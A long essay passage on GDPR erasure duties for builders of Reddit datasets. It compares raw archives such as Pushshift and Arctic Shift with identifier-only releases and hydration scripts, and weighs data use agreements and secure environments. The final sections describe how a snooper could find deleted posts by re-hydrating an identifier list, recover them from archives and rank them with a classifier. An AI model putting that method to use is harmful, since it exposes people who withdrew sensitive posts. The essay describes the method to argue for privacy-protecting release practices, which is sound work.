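Under Article 17(2), a dataset builder who has made personal data public must take reasonable steps to inform other controllers processing it that the person it concerns wants them to erase their links and copies. Ireland's Data Protection Commission says in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* that what is reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost.

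A dataset builder's ability to notify recipients of an erasure request depends largely on how she released the dataset. If 12 teams gave their email addresses on an access form, she can write to all of them in a few minutes. If she put a raw archive behind an open link, she can post a notice on the download page, but most people who already have the file will never see it, and she can't delete their copies.

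She has to inform the other teams, but she isn't responsible for making them comply. Each team is the controller for its own copy and must decide whether an exception applies to it. A team that chose quiet_heron's post as one of ten for a close study might have a better reason than she does for keeping it.

### One request from receipt to reply

Suppose quiet_heron emails the researcher on 3 March: "Your dataset has my post about lending money to my sister. She's found it. Please take it out." His request is valid even though he doesn't mention the GDPR, and the university has to tell him by 3 April what it has done. One post is unlikely to justify an extension, but if the request were complex or many arrived together, the university could take until 3 June, as long as it explained the delay to him by 3 April.

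**Checking the requester's identity.** The researcher doesn't know quiet_heron's legal name, so a copy of his passport wouldn't show that the account is his, and it would give her more personal data to protect. She can ask him to send a message from the account instead. Sun and colleagues found eight decisions against organisations that demanded too much proof of identity. Groupon and Twitter, for example, had asked for national identity documents that people hadn't needed to open their accounts.

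If the person requesting erasure has closed the quiet_heron account, the dataset builder could accept an old notification from Reddit or a draft of the post as proof that the account was his. She can be lenient because an impostor could at most remove one post from the benchmark. Sun and colleagues found no case in which a regulator penalised a controller for granting a request that it should have refused. She would need to be much stricter with someone who wanted a copy of quiet_heron's data.

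A dataset builder may have replaced the usernames with random codes and destroyed the list that linked them. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller that doesn't need to know who people are doesn't have to keep identifying information just to comply with the regulation. If a user requests erasure and the builder can show that she can't identify him, she must tell him so where possible, and she doesn't have to grant the request unless he gives her enough information to identify him in the data. A link to the post or a sentence from it would help, since she can search her files for either, but she would still need some sign that he wrote it.

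A dataset builder can't rely on Article 11 just because the dataset is badly organised. Clearview AI built a facial recognition system from billions of photographs on the internet. When people asked for erasure, it found that it couldn't pick out all the pictures of a given person. Several regulators fined it in 2022, as Sun and colleagues recount. Clearview could hardly have argued that it had no need to identify people, because its product was designed to identify them. Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping each post's identifier in a separate, restricted file, which they also need for checking whether users have deleted their posts.

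She then looks for other copies, such as the labellers' spreadsheets, saved model outputs that repeat the post, and the examples in her draft paper. Erasing the post from back-ups is harder, because altering a back-up can damage it. The EDPB accepts that a controller may sometimes have to leave a back-up unaltered, but expects the controller to record erasure requests and apply them again if it restores the system. A short list of erased identifiers, stored apart from the dataset, would be enough.

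The user quiet_heron has objected for a reason personal to him, and the dataset builder has no overriding reason to keep his post. The research exception doesn't apply either, because erasing the post wouldn't seriously harm the benchmark. She therefore erases the text, the identifier, the label and each model's answer to that post. Replacing his username with a new code wouldn't be enough, although the EDPB found organisations that did something similar and treated it as deletion. She can keep model A's published score of 75%, which reveals nothing about him.

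The dataset builder sends the post's identifier to the 12 other teams that have copies and asks them to erase the post. On the public download page, she says only that the dataset has changed, because a public list of erased posts would lead readers to the ones people most wanted to hide.

In her reply to quiet_heron, she tells him what she has erased, when the last back-up will expire and that she has written to the other teams. She also explains that Reddit controls its own copy, so the post will stay on the forum until he deletes it there. If she had refused, she would have had to give her reasons and tell him that he could complain to the regulator or go to court. Sun and colleagues report that regulators agreed Google and Spotify had been right to reject two requests but fined them for explaining the refusals badly.

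### How organisations handle requests in practice

During 2025, 32 European data protection authorities examined how controllers carry out erasure, and the European Data Protection Board published the combined results in February 2026. Most of the 764 organisations that responded had little practice, having received no erasure requests in the previous two years. Seventeen authorities were concerned about organisations whose procedure for handling requests was missing or incomplete. More than a dozen reported problems with how organisations used the exceptions to the right to erasure, which some applied automatically without assessing the individual case.

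Half of the authorities raised concerns about back-ups. Even so, nearly two thirds rated compliance as "average", a few rated it as high, and those that took enforcement action found that most refusals were justified. Actual compliance may be worse than these findings suggest. The authorities contacted 7,943 organisations, many of them for a voluntary survey, and organisations that ignore erasure requests might well have been less likely to respond.

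Sun and colleagues analysed 205 enforcement decisions from the GDPR's first five years that cited Article 17, to see how controllers mishandled erasure requests. In 54 cases the controller never replied, and in 25 it replied late. In 78, the controller misapplied exceptions or overlooked how other laws affected the request. In 17, it told people their data had been deleted when it had done nothing. Some decisions involved more than one failure. The researchers then examined 40 decisions from the sixth year and found no new kind of failure.

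Only five of the 205 decisions were about failing to pass an erasure on to other systems or organisations, but the problem may not be rare. Sun and colleagues point out that failures in dealing with people are easier to catch than failures inside a computer system. If the researcher doesn't answer his email, quiet_heron will notice, but he can't tell whether a team abroad kept his post after she wrote to them.

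About 55% of the decisions carried no fine. The fines averaged €1.09 million, but that average includes a €27.8 million fine against the Italian telecommunications company TIM, so it is a poor guide to what a university would face. The EDPB mentions a Dutch fine of €6,000 for a controller that ignored requests and had no system for dealing with them.

### The United Kingdom and California

The UK kept the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*) as domestic law when it left the EU, including Article 17. quiet_heron would have much the same rights against a British university, including the one-month time limit, and the university could use the same research exception. British courts may take account of the Banco Popular ruling but don't have to follow it, and the EDPB's guidelines don't bind the British regulator. A British judge could therefore take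 a different view of post identifiers.

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people a much weaker right to deletion than the GDPR does. It lets residents ask a business to delete personal information that it collected from them, normally within 45 days. The Act applies to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, so most universities fall outside it. It also excludes information that a business reasonably believes the person has lawfully made available to the general public, which would cover many Reddit posts. Like the GDPR, the Act has an exception for research that deletion is likely to seriously impair, but a business can use it only if the person gave informed consent to the research. A Californian company with a dataset of public advice posts would seldom need this exception, because the Act would rarely require it to delete the posts.

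## Why publishing a raw archive defeats deletion

The researcher could pass on quiet_heron's request because 12 teams had given her their email addresses. Suppose she had instead published a raw archive of the text and username of all 40,000 posts at a link anyone could open. At about 1,000 characters a post, the file would be around 40 megabytes, which most people could download in seconds. Her university's server might count the downloads, but it wouldn't collect names.

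Some of the people who downloaded the file would pass it on. A lecturer might put it on a course page, and a student might upload it to a code-sharing site with her project. Another team might merge it with three other sets of advice posts and publish the result under a new name. Anyone who used the merged version might never hear of the original or visit its download page. After a year, nobody could list everyone who had the posts.

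Then quiet_heron deletes his post. Reddit stops showing it and notifies the companies that license its data, but it can't notify the people who downloaded the archive, because it doesn't know who they are. The researcher doesn't know either, so if he asks her to remove the post, she can't pass his request on. The people with copies can read them without visiting Reddit, so they have no reason to notice that the post is gone. A deletion reaches a copy only if the holder checks the platform or hears about it from someone who knows them, and an open download doesn't provide for either.

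Suppose users delete 2,000 of the 40,000 posts in the first year, and 500 copies of the file exist. Each copy still contains all 2,000, so a million copies of deleted posts survive. Most would sit unread in old folders, so that figure exaggerates the harm in one way. But quiet_heron's sister needs only one searchable copy to find his post, so he wouldn't be much safer if 450 of the 500 holders deleted theirs.

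### Pushshift's archive of Reddit

Pushshift, which many Reddit researchers once relied on, published a raw archive of almost the whole site. Its creator, Jason Baumgartner, spent 14 months copying Reddit's public text and finished in July 2015, according to ArchiveTeam, a volunteer group that preserves websites. By April 2019 the collection had grown to about 652 million posts and 5.6 billion comments, according to *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020). Each record held the username, the time, the forum and the full text. Anyone could download the monthly files from Pushshift's website, and Pushshift asked only for a citation.

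Researchers liked Pushshift because it returned up to 500 items per request, compared with at most 100 from Reddit's own API, and could search the full text of everything it held. By late 2019, more than 100 peer-reviewed papers had used it, on subjects that included extremism, addiction, eating disorders and mental health. Volunteer moderators could use it to look up what a troublesome user had written before, even if the user had since deleted it.

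Pushshift often collected a post within 24 hours, as Reagle notes, so it saved many posts before their authors took them down. According to ArchiveTeam, it didn't save later edits. If quiet_heron had waited a week and then cut the sentence about his sister's drinking, the archive would have kept the original.

Users could ask Pushshift to remove their data, but only if they knew the archive existed. At one point the backlog of requests was more than a year long. Meanwhile, other websites used Pushshift to show deleted posts. Readers could open one of these sites, Unddit, by replacing the "re" in a Reddit discussion's address with "un", and see what people had deleted from that discussion.

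Even a successful deletion request didn't reach every copy. A short-lived alternative called Archivesort ran on old Pushshift files and still held data that Pushshift had removed. Reagle mentions two more versions that researchers used, one on Google's BigQuery and one in ConvoKit, a research toolkit from Cornell University.

### The 2023 cut-off and the copies that followed

ArchiveTeam records that Pushshift stopped collecting on 1 May 2023, when Reddit banned it, and that its older files became inaccessible a week later. *A System for Dynamically Tracking Content Moderation on Reddit* (Baker and Kadiyala, 2026) attributes the ban to a dispute over breaches of Reddit's Data API Terms. Reagle's blog post *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion* lists privacy among the purported reasons, because Pushshift kept deleted posts, made users opt out separately and was slow to act on their requests. Reddit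 had also announced two weeks earlier that it would charge for heavier use of its API, and a free copy of the whole site would have undercut that plan. The privacy and commercial motives are both plausible, and they are compatible.

Pushshift later reopened, but only to moderators. Under Pushshift's *NCRI Reddit Access* terms, users must certify that they moderate a Reddit forum, use the data only for moderation and members' safety, and redistribute nothing. They log in through Reddit and receive an access code that expires after 24 hours.

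The ban did not remove the files that people had already downloaded. A torrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another instead of from a central server, offers Reddit's posts and comments from June 2005 to December 2022. Further torrents cover the first three months of 2023. Researchers still use these files. *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) uses a version with the 20,000 largest forums and mentions a newer one with 40,000.

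Other people also took over collecting the posts. *Project Arctic Shift* (Heitmann, 2023) offers bulk files, an API and a search page to researchers, moderators "and everyone else". It has its own removal form and links to separate forms for Pushshift and another archive, PullPush, and to the Internet Archive's instructions for requesting a removal. A user who wants his posts removed from all four must therefore make four requests. quiet_heron can check whether Arctic Shift has his posts by typing his username into the search page, but anyone else who knows the username, such as his sister, can run the same search.

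The *Arctic Shift Reddit Archive*, hosted on Hugging Face, copies Arctic Shift's files into a more convenient format, and its makers suggest using it to train language models. When they updated its description on 25 March 2026, they had uploaded 1.6 billion posts and comments, with more than half of the monthly files still to come. The full archive was to run up to February 2026, almost three years after Reddit cut Pushshift off.

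According to the dataset's description, posts deleted after capture may still have their original text, and nobody has stripped out personal information. Anyone who finds something that should be taken down can open a discussion on the dataset's page, where other visitors can read the request. The makers' program skips any month it has already uploaded, so if Arctic Shift removed quiet_heron's post from an old file, the Hugging Face version would probably keep it until somebody processed that month again.

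### Whether people who delete their posts worry about copies

Roughly half the authors in Reagle's three advice forums had deleted their posts within about five months. The share on r/Advice was already slightly higher before 2022, at 52% for posts from 2018 and 53% for posts from 2020. It was lower, at 32%, in a group of forums on subjects such as depression and addiction.

To see when people delete posts, Reagle followed 5,390 new ones for 100 days from July 2022, checking each at least twice a day. The first day without any deletion or removal came after 29 days in one forum, 35 in another and 45 in the third. After 90 days, Reddit began taking down posts that seemed to come from closed accounts. A researcher who waits six weeks can therefore still collect posts whose authors have already left the site.

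In 2021, Reagle interviewed 30 people who had deleted posts, six of them using "throwaway" accounts opened for a single purpose. Ten had deleted because they feared exposure or wanted the post off their profile, and nine because they had got their answer. Of the 17 who discussed whether they knew about archives and undelete sites, 11 had not known about them. Yet of the 23 who said how they felt about surviving copies, 16 had no concern, four had mild concern and three had moderate concern.

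Those answers are the best reason to think that the harm from raw archives is smaller than the number of copies suggests. But interviewees were unconcerned only as long as nobody could connect the post with the rest of their activity or with their identity. One throwaway user felt there was "no way to tie it back to me". A raw archive with usernames makes that connection possible, because someone can search for one username and rebuild the profile that the author had cleaned up.

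The interviewees were probably also calmer than most. Only about 7% of the people he messaged replied, and fewer than 2% of those with throwaway accounts did. Someone who panicked about a post might not answer a stranger's questions about it. The interviews also took place years before Lermen and Carlini showed how cheaply a language model can identify pseudonymous users.

Even in these reassuring figures, three of 23 people were more than mildly concerned. At the same rate, the 2,000 deleted posts in the example would include about 260 whose authors felt that way. The sample is far too small to make that estimate reliable, but whatever the true number, the dataset's builder cannot tell which authors are concerned.

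### What happens when a builder withdraws the whole dataset

A builder who regrets publishing a raw archive can take all of it down, but machine-learning researchers who tried this with photographs of people had discouraging results. In 2019 Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of faces. The same year, DukeMTMC's creators withdrew their footage from eight surveillance cameras at Duke University, which they had used without the consent of the people filmed.

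In *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan looked for remaining copies of two withdrawn datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC. MS-Celeb-1M was still available from Academic Torrents and the Internet Archive. They couldn't find the original DukeMTMC, but two derived datasets still contained its images. They also checked a fifth of the papers that cited either dataset or its derivatives. In that sample, researchers had used MS-Celeb-1M or a derivative 54 times in papers published in 2020, and DukeMTMC or a derivative 73 times. If the sample was typical, there were more than 600 uses in the year after the withdrawals.

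Derived versions of MS-Celeb-1M kept the data acceptable for research after Microsoft took the original down. A group at Imperial College London had offered a cleaned-up version as training data for a competition at a 2019 conference. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) then used that version to study what being in a training set means for the people in it, although the researchers knew about the takedown.

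Some of the continued use may have been innocent. Microsoft told a newspaper that it had retired the dataset's website because the research challenge was over, which gave users no reason to stop. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) notes that three of six well-known withdrawals came without explanation, and recommends a permanent page that gives the reasons and says what users should do. Such a page would help careful researchers, but it would be less helpful to anyone using a dataset that incorporates the withdrawn one. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) raises this danger in its discussion of "zombie datasets".

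These datasets contained photographs, but the same mechanism applies to posts. When van Strien withdrew his dataset of Bluesky posts, other people published larger ones. Withdrawing a whole dataset is the easy case, since it happens once and newspapers may report it. If researchers kept using datasets whose withdrawal had made the news, they are unlikely to notice that one author has deleted one post out of 40,000.

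### The case for keeping archives

The most obvious good reason for an archive is reproducibility, because a second team can check a result only if it has the same posts. Baker and Kadiyala write that Reddit's ban on distributing deleted content has effectively destroyed the reproducibility of earlier work that used Pushshift.

Research on moderation suffers most, because it depends on the posts that moderators remove. One study that Baker and Kadiyala summarise found that moderators acted unfairly against users whose political views they opposed. Researchers can't test this claim using only the posts that moderators left up.

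As a replacement, they wrote a program that lets each team record Reddit posts as they appear and check at set intervals what has happened to them. In a trial, it followed 1,807 users for three days. The program doesn't share the data it collects, a restriction its makers consider necessary to comply with Reddit's policy. But it can't recover anything posted before a team started running it, and another team that wants to check the findings has to start over with different posts.

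The need to study posts that moderators removed does not justify keeping posts that users deleted. The website Reveddit used Pushshift to show removed posts but not deleted ones, and an archive of moderation decisions could follow the same rule. It would still have gaps, especially on r/AmItheAsshole, where many posts were both removed and deleted. It might also keep posts that users would have deleted if a moderator had not already hidden them.

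Without a public archive, it is harder for researchers to stay independent of the platform, because a company that controls the only record of its site can decide who gets to examine its mistakes. In Fast Company Middle East, researchers at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab describe asking Reddit for access and hearing nothing for months, until they used a personal connection at the company. When Reddit cut off Pushshift, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research pointed out in an open letter to Steve Huffman, *Restricting Reddit Data Access Threatens Online Safety & Public-Interest Research*, that communities, journalists and thousands of academics used Pushshift.

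That record has since become harder for historians and journalists to reach. *Update to Tooling* (2023) announced that Media Cloud's search tool for researchers had dropped Reddit and X. In April 2024, the Internet Archive's copies of ArchiveTeam's Reddit collection became impossible to download because other people had been training AI models on them. Social Media Today reported that Reddit began blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine in August 2025, also because of AI companies.

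These are strong reasons for someone other than Reddit to keep a copy, but they don't show that everyone should be able to download it. A university library could hold the archive, let researchers work on it there and remove posts as users delete them. The library would then decide who gets in, and it might be as slow as Reddit. That is a real drawback, but applicants could complain or try another library, while quiet_heron has no way to get deleted posts removed from a torrent.

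### Which remedies restore deletion

A dataset builder who still wants to share text can take several precautions. Some make it possible to remove a post from shared copies after a user deletes it, while others only reduce the harm from copies that remain.

| Precaution | Can a later deletion reach the copies? | Effect on exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Removing usernames | No | Readers have to search for the text to find its author |
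| Waiting six weeks before collecting | No | Far fewer posts are still to be deleted |
| Registration | Only if recipients act when told | Keeps out casual visitors |
| Registration with a signed duty to delete | Yes, for recipients who comply | Also forbids passing the file on |
| Access in a secure environment | Yes, for everything held there | Only approved people see the posts |

Removing usernames is the weakest protection, because the text stays searchable. Even after an author deletes a post, anyone can search for a sentence from it in an archive that kept the usernames and find the author's username. One open raw archive can therefore undo the anonymisation in every other dataset that overlaps with it. Published papers that quote posts have the same weakness. Reagle cites a survey of 727 research reports on Reddit, of which 28.5% quoted users directly and only 2.5% tried to disguise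 the words.

Registration at least gives dataset builders a list of people to contact. Builders interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) had trouble tracing what happened to their data after release, and the paper recommends making users register or prove who they are before they get access. Knowing who is asking also lets builders refuse requests. In the blog post *On Forgetting*, a collector of 13.5 million tweets about the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, describes ignoring a request from a small defence contractor, which could have downloaded the tweets if they had been available at an open link.

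Listing recipients doesn't oblige them to delete anything, so the builder also needs each one to sign a data use agreement. Recipients would promise to erase posts on notice, confirm the erasure and not share the file. Such promises often fail on their own. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) observes that many builders restrict their data to non-commercial research but can't enforce this once others have it. The licence for MS-Celeb-1M had the same restriction, yet Peng and colleagues found that only three of 21 online repositories offering models trained on the dataset repeated the restriction.

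Signed agreements with named institutions should work better than a licence that nobody reads, particularly if the builder regularly sends out lists of deletions and cuts off teams that don't respond. If 475 of the 500 recipients comply, the million surviving copies of deleted posts fall to 50,000. If the other 25 keep their files private, quiet_heron's sister probably won't find his post. But students graduate and email addresses lapse, and if one recipient leaks the file, the people who get it that way won't have signed an agreement.

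Only a secure environment lets the researcher honor deletions without relying on hundreds of strangers to delete their copies. She keeps the posts on her university's computers, and approved teams log in and run their models there. When quiet_heron deletes his post, she deletes her copy, and no team can open it again. She has to check what teams take out, since a table of a model's mistakes could include whole posts. She also has to pay for the computers, and a company may refuse to run an unreleased model on them. If she wants a public benchmark that anyone can run at home, she will have to publish only the posts' identifiers, without the text.

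## Releasing identifiers instead of text

If a researcher publishes only post identifiers, each recipient must retrieve the text from Reddit before testing a model on it. Reddit won't supply a post that its author has deleted.

### How the method works

The researcher would prepare the release in five steps:

1. Collect the 40,000 posts through Reddit's API and store them, with their identifiers, on her university's computers.
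2. Label each post as a money, work, family or health problem.
3. Assign each post to a split, such as the training split, which developers use to adjust a model, or the test split, which they use to score it.
4. Remove the text, titles, usernames and times, leaving only the identifier, label and split.
5. Publish that file with a hydration script, a short program that requests the posts from Reddit.

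A recipient registers with Reddit, accepts its terms and gives the script the access key Reddit issues. The script sends the identifiers to Reddit and saves any text Reddit returns beside the labels. Reddit's API can return up to 100 posts per request, so at the free limit of 100 requests a minute, downloading the whole benchmark would take about four minutes.

Suppose one team runs the script on 1 March and another on 1 June. Between those dates, quiet_heron deletes his post and another user edits hers. In these invented rows, the first three columns are the published file and the last two show what each team receives.

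| Identifier | Label | Split | Text on 1 March | Text on 1 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zq40a1 | Family | Test | Should I stop lending money to my sister? She drinks. | Nothing |
| zq40c7 | Work | Training | My boss reads my messages. Can he do that? | My boss reads my messages. Can he do that? |
| zq41f2 | Money | Test | I can't pay my rent this month. | Solved, thanks everyone! |

Because quiet_heron has deleted his post, the June team never receives it. The researcher has done nothing between the two dates and doesn't need to know about the deletion. The team does receive the edited post, but its label no longer fits the text. Reddit may also return a placeholder such as "[deleted]" instead of nothing, and the script has to filter these out or the model will classify them as posts.

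The March team still has quiet_heron's post, and will keep it unless they fetch the posts again and delete their copies of any that are no longer available. If 100 teams hydrated the benchmark at an even rate over a year, and he deleted his post after three months, 25 teams would have the post and the other 75 would never get it. If the benchmark were released as a raw archive instead, all 100 teams would have the post.

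### The Hydrator and twarc

Few researchers were publishing tweet identifiers in 2017, although Twitter's terms allowed it. *The Catalog and the Hydrator* (2017), by Documenting the Now, points out that even researchers who found a file of identifiers might not know how to turn it back into tweets. Documenting the Now, a project on the ethics and tools of archiving social media, had already helped write twarc, a program that collects tweets through Twitter's API. It then added a catalogue of 35 identifier datasets, on subjects such as the Ferguson protests and the Panama Papers, listing where each one was stored.

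The Hydrator was a desktop application for people who didn't want to write code. A researcher logged in with her own Twitter account and loaded a file of identifiers. The program requested the tweets within Twitter's rate limits, which could take weeks, and could save them as a spreadsheet. Only the person running it had access to the tweets it retrieved.

Documenting the Now accepted that a second researcher might not get the same tweets as the first. It called this "a feature not a bug", because the people who wrote the tweets might never have agreed to be in a study. The project was particularly concerned about protesters and marginalised groups, for whom staying visible can be dangerous. It also cited a survey in which a third of Twitter users weren't sure whether tweets were public by default.

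It made an exception for powerful people and praised Politwoops, a service that publishes tweets politicians have deleted. The Hydrator cannot retrieve a deleted tweet, whether a minister or a protester posted it. Someone studying how politicians delete tweets therefore needs an archive.

The Hydrator also relied on cheap access. In 2017, a student with a Twitter account could hydrate a dataset for free, but X now charges for it. Hydration still excludes deleted posts, but researchers who can't pay can no longer use it.

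### The German clustering benchmark

Wehrli and colleagues used the same method for the German Reddit posts in their benchmark of embedding models. These models turn each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar numbers. The benchmark measures how well those numbers separate posts by subject.

The two datasets contain popular posts from 80 German-language forums, such as r/Bundesliga and r/Finanzen. One has 40,181 titles, and the other has 40,305 titles with post text. Ten samples were drawn from each dataset, covering between 10 and 50 forums. An algorithm grouped the posts in each sample using the numbers a model produced for each post. Scores range from 0 to 100, and a model scores 100 only if each group contains posts from a single forum and each forum's posts are all in one group. The best model scored 55.9 on the full posts and 38.5 on the titles.

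Wehrli and colleagues published the identifiers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, along with two scripts. A user gets an access key from Reddit, enters it in a settings file and runs the first script to download the posts. The second script divides them into the ten samples. Posts that are no longer available at download are missing from the samples.

Each post's label in this benchmark is the forum it came from, which anyone who opens the post can see. This makes it an easier case than the advice benchmark, where the labels are the researcher's own judgements about people's problems.

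Wehrli and colleagues did publish the text of one post in their paper, a question about how much to tip delivery drivers, to show readers what the data looks like. The question is unlikely to embarrass anyone, but the person who posted it can't delete it from the paper. Researchers who release only identifiers should treat the quotations in their articles with the same care as the dataset.

### Does their ethical argument hold?

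The authors say in their ethics statement that anyone can reproduce their results from identifiers because Reddit's API is open. They object that Pushshift gave Reddit posts to people who had never accepted Reddit's terms. They say that users own their posts and can delete them under those terms, and that the GDPR gives people a right to erasure. In their view, sharing posts with anonymous recipients makes it "practically impossible" for users to invoke these rights. They conclude that researchers should get Reddit data only through the official API.

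The premise about open access was roughly true at the time. In a presentation on Reddit data, Haensch (2022) explained that any registered user could use the API after filling in a request and authenticating. Reddit now approves applicants case by case, and a team that it turns down cannot use the identifiers to retrieve the text, so it cannot use the benchmark. This weakens the argument a good deal, because withholding the text inconveniences other researchers only slightly if they can all fetch it themselves, but not otherwise.

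The phrase "owned by Reddit users" is right about copyright, but people's ability to delete their posts doesn't come from ownership. Ownership also protects the wrong person in quiet_heron's case, since he owns the words but they expose his sister. The authors could drop the appeal to ownership and say only that people often have good reasons to withdraw a post and that a dataset builder shouldn't stop them.

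The right to erasure is also narrower than the ethics statement suggests, because it has conditions and exceptions. But it doesn't depend on whether the recipient has accepted Reddit's terms. A European university that downloads posts from a torrent has the same duties under the GDPR as one that uses the API.

Wehrli and colleagues' claim of "practically impossible" is easier to defend. quiet_heron would still have his legal rights, but he can't use them against people nobody can name. However, this is an objection only to sharing posts with anonymous recipients, not to giving the text to 12 named teams that have promised to honour deletions, so it doesn't show that everyone must use the API.

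The same objection applies, less severely, to Wehrli and colleagues' own release. People can download the identifiers from GitHub without giving a name, then use them to retrieve the posts through Reddit's API. If a poster asked for erasure, Wehrli and colleagues could remove the identifier, but they wouldn't know who already had the text. Reddit has at least issued a key to everyone who used the API, so it knows who they are.

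### Why the older API terms don't help later users

Wehrli and colleagues published their paper in September 2023, three months after Reddit's stricter API terms took effect. They explain in a footnote that they did the work under the older, more permissive terms. On GitHub, they warn more bluntly that Reddit will most likely no longer allow people to use its data for such purposes.

The older terms may cover what the three authors did, but anyone who hydrates the list today fetches the posts under Reddit's current terms, regardless of when the authors made the list. The list's usefulness therefore depends on what permission each recipient can get, whereas a raw archive can be used without Reddit's help, even if its legal status is doubtful.

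Wehrli and colleagues tested 12 existing models on the posts, and an academic with Reddit's approval can probably do the same. The team also continued training a German model, GBERT, on the benchmark's texts, which raised its scores on short texts by about 30%. Reddit now requires explicit consent for any model training, so anyone repeating that experiment on the Reddit posts would need to ask for it.

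The advice benchmark's builder can cite the German benchmark as a model for preparing her files, but not as evidence that Reddit currently permits identifier lists.

### How MTEB distributes Reddit posts

Wehrli and colleagues chose Reddit partly to make their results comparable with the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a popular collection of tests with a public leaderboard. MTEB's Reddit data is a raw archive.

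MTEB's *reddit clustering p2p* dataset on Hugging Face contains the titles and text of 459,399 English posts. The preview on its page shows the start of posts by someone diagnosed with ADHD and someone who believes their parents have a personality disorder. A companion dataset, MTEB's *RedditClustering.v2*, contains titles from 199 forums, including an advice forum. Its page showed 1,034 downloads in one month.

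The titles come with the name of the forum but no post identifiers. That hides the link to the author's account, though a search for the title may restore it. It also makes deletions harder to honour, because users of the dataset can't use identifiers to check which posts still exist on Reddit. They would have to search for each title and guess which result is the right one.

MTEB's *Clustering* task list gives the licence for the English Reddit data as "not specified". It also includes Vietnamese versions, which another team machine-translated and released under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt them. A translator normally needs the copyright owner's permission, so that team may have granted rights it didn't have. People who delete an English post are also unlikely to look for a Vietnamese translation of it.

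The list includes the German book descriptions and news articles that Wehrli and colleagues contributed, but no German Reddit task. Their paper says that their datasets are part of MTEB, but the GitHub page makes clear that the Reddit ones are not. This is probably because MTEB's users run a test with a few lines of code that download the data automatically, which doesn't suit a dataset that requires each user to have their own Reddit key.

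So the standard tool still included the raw English posts but not the release that respects deletions. Researchers still use the raw posts. *Incremental Graph Construction Enables Robust Spectral Clustering of Texts* (2026) reports experiments on both English Reddit datasets, and *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), a practical guide, links to the Reddit titles as one of its test datasets for clustering.

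Teams in a hurry will usually choose a dataset that loads immediately, and other teams will then need the same dataset to compare results. Builders who release only identifiers can therefore expect fewer users. Benchmark libraries could reduce this disadvantage by running hydration scripts for their users, or by declining to host raw posts.

### Four million requests for help

*Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit*, a study mostly by Google researchers, used a similar method on a hundred times as many posts. The researchers started with a crawl of more than two billion posts and fine-tuned a language model to find those in which people asked for help with problems such as scams, hacked accounts and harassment. The model found 4,078,631 such posts by about 2.7 million users.

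The released dataset contains web addresses and labels but not the text of the posts, partly because of Reddit's terms and partly because users may later delete their posts. Anyone who wants the text has to fetch it in a way that respects Reddit's controls. Fetching it through the API would take about seven hours at 100 posts per request.

A web address can be used to find a post, as an identifier can, but it can disclose more. The address that Reddit normally gives a post includes the forum's name and the first words of the title. If a builder publishes addresses in that form, part of what the user wrote stays in the dataset after the post is deleted. Cutting each address down to the identifier avoids this and works just as well.

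The researchers checked in January 2026 whether the forums they had found were still open. They left out 1,349 that had become private or that Reddit had banned or quarantined. They don't describe a similar check for individual posts, so their list may include posts from as far back as 2021 that users had already deleted. A dataset builder can easily run that check on the day of release by hydrating her own list and dropping any posts she can't retrieve.

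They suggest that anyone who wants to rebuild the original collection use Reddit's API or Pushshift, and they remind readers to study the restrictions on each. Pushshift may still include deleted posts that the API leaves out.

### Matching identifiers to old archives

Hydration omits deleted text only if the posts are fetched from Reddit itself. Arctic Shift publishes the historical Pushshift archive and newer data, with monthly updates, according to the Community Data Science Collective's documentation for its Reddit tools. These archives use Reddit's identifiers, so someone who has the files can look up zq40a1 and read quiet_heron's post, with his username, long after he deleted it. Matching all 40,000 identifiers takes one command in an ordinary database program.

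Some builders intend recipients to look up the identifiers in an archive. *german reddit korpus*, a collection of German posts and comments for linguists, provides identifiers so that others can extract the same texts from Pushshift's files without repeating all the processing. Releasing only identifiers in this way protects users no better than a raw archive does, because Pushshift's files don't change when somebody deletes a post.

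An identifier list adds less to the danger than the archive does, since quiet_heron's sister could already search an archive for his username. But a stranger who didn't know what to search for would have had to find quiet_heron's post among hundreds of millions. The benchmark selects the post for the stranger and labels it as being about a family problem.

The advice benchmark's builder can't prevent people from matching its identifiers to text from other sources. She can write her hydration script to use only Reddit's API and forbid other sources in the dataset's licence, which careful users of the dataset will respect. Waiting six weeks before collecting posts would also keep most deleted posts out of her list of identifiers.

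### Finding out what people deleted

Recipients can also use the list to discover deletions. If a team hydrates it in March and again in June, the posts returned only in March are those that users or moderators removed in between. Each check takes about four minutes for 40,000 posts. At the same rate, checking the 652 million posts that Pushshift held in April 2019 would take about six weeks, so a short list of sensitive posts makes the deleted ones much faster to find.

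*Forgetting the Forgotten with Lethe* (Minaei, Mondal and colleagues, 2017) described the general problem that users who delete posts show a persistent observer which ones are worth reading. Services were already collecting deleted posts. One of them, Uneddit, offered more than 942 million deleted Reddit comments by August 2017.

People delete most posts for mundane reasons, such as typing errors or outdated content, but a program can pick out the damaging ones. Minaei, Mouli and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Deletions for Protecting Withdrawn Posts on Social Platforms*, had crowdworkers label more than 4,000 deleted tweets as damaging or not, then trained a classifier on them. It reached an F-score of 75%, compared with 48% for random guessing. The F-score combines the share of flagged posts that are damaging with the share of damaging posts that are flagged. If both were 75%, the program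 would find 75 of every 100 damaging posts and wrongly flag 25 others. Because the crowdworkers hadn't written the tweets, they may have missed harms that only the author would recognise.

A snooper could combine these methods on the advice benchmark by hydrating the list of identifiers, noting which posts are gone, reading those posts in an archive and ranking them with a classifier. The ranking would probably be better now because language models have improved a lot since 2020.

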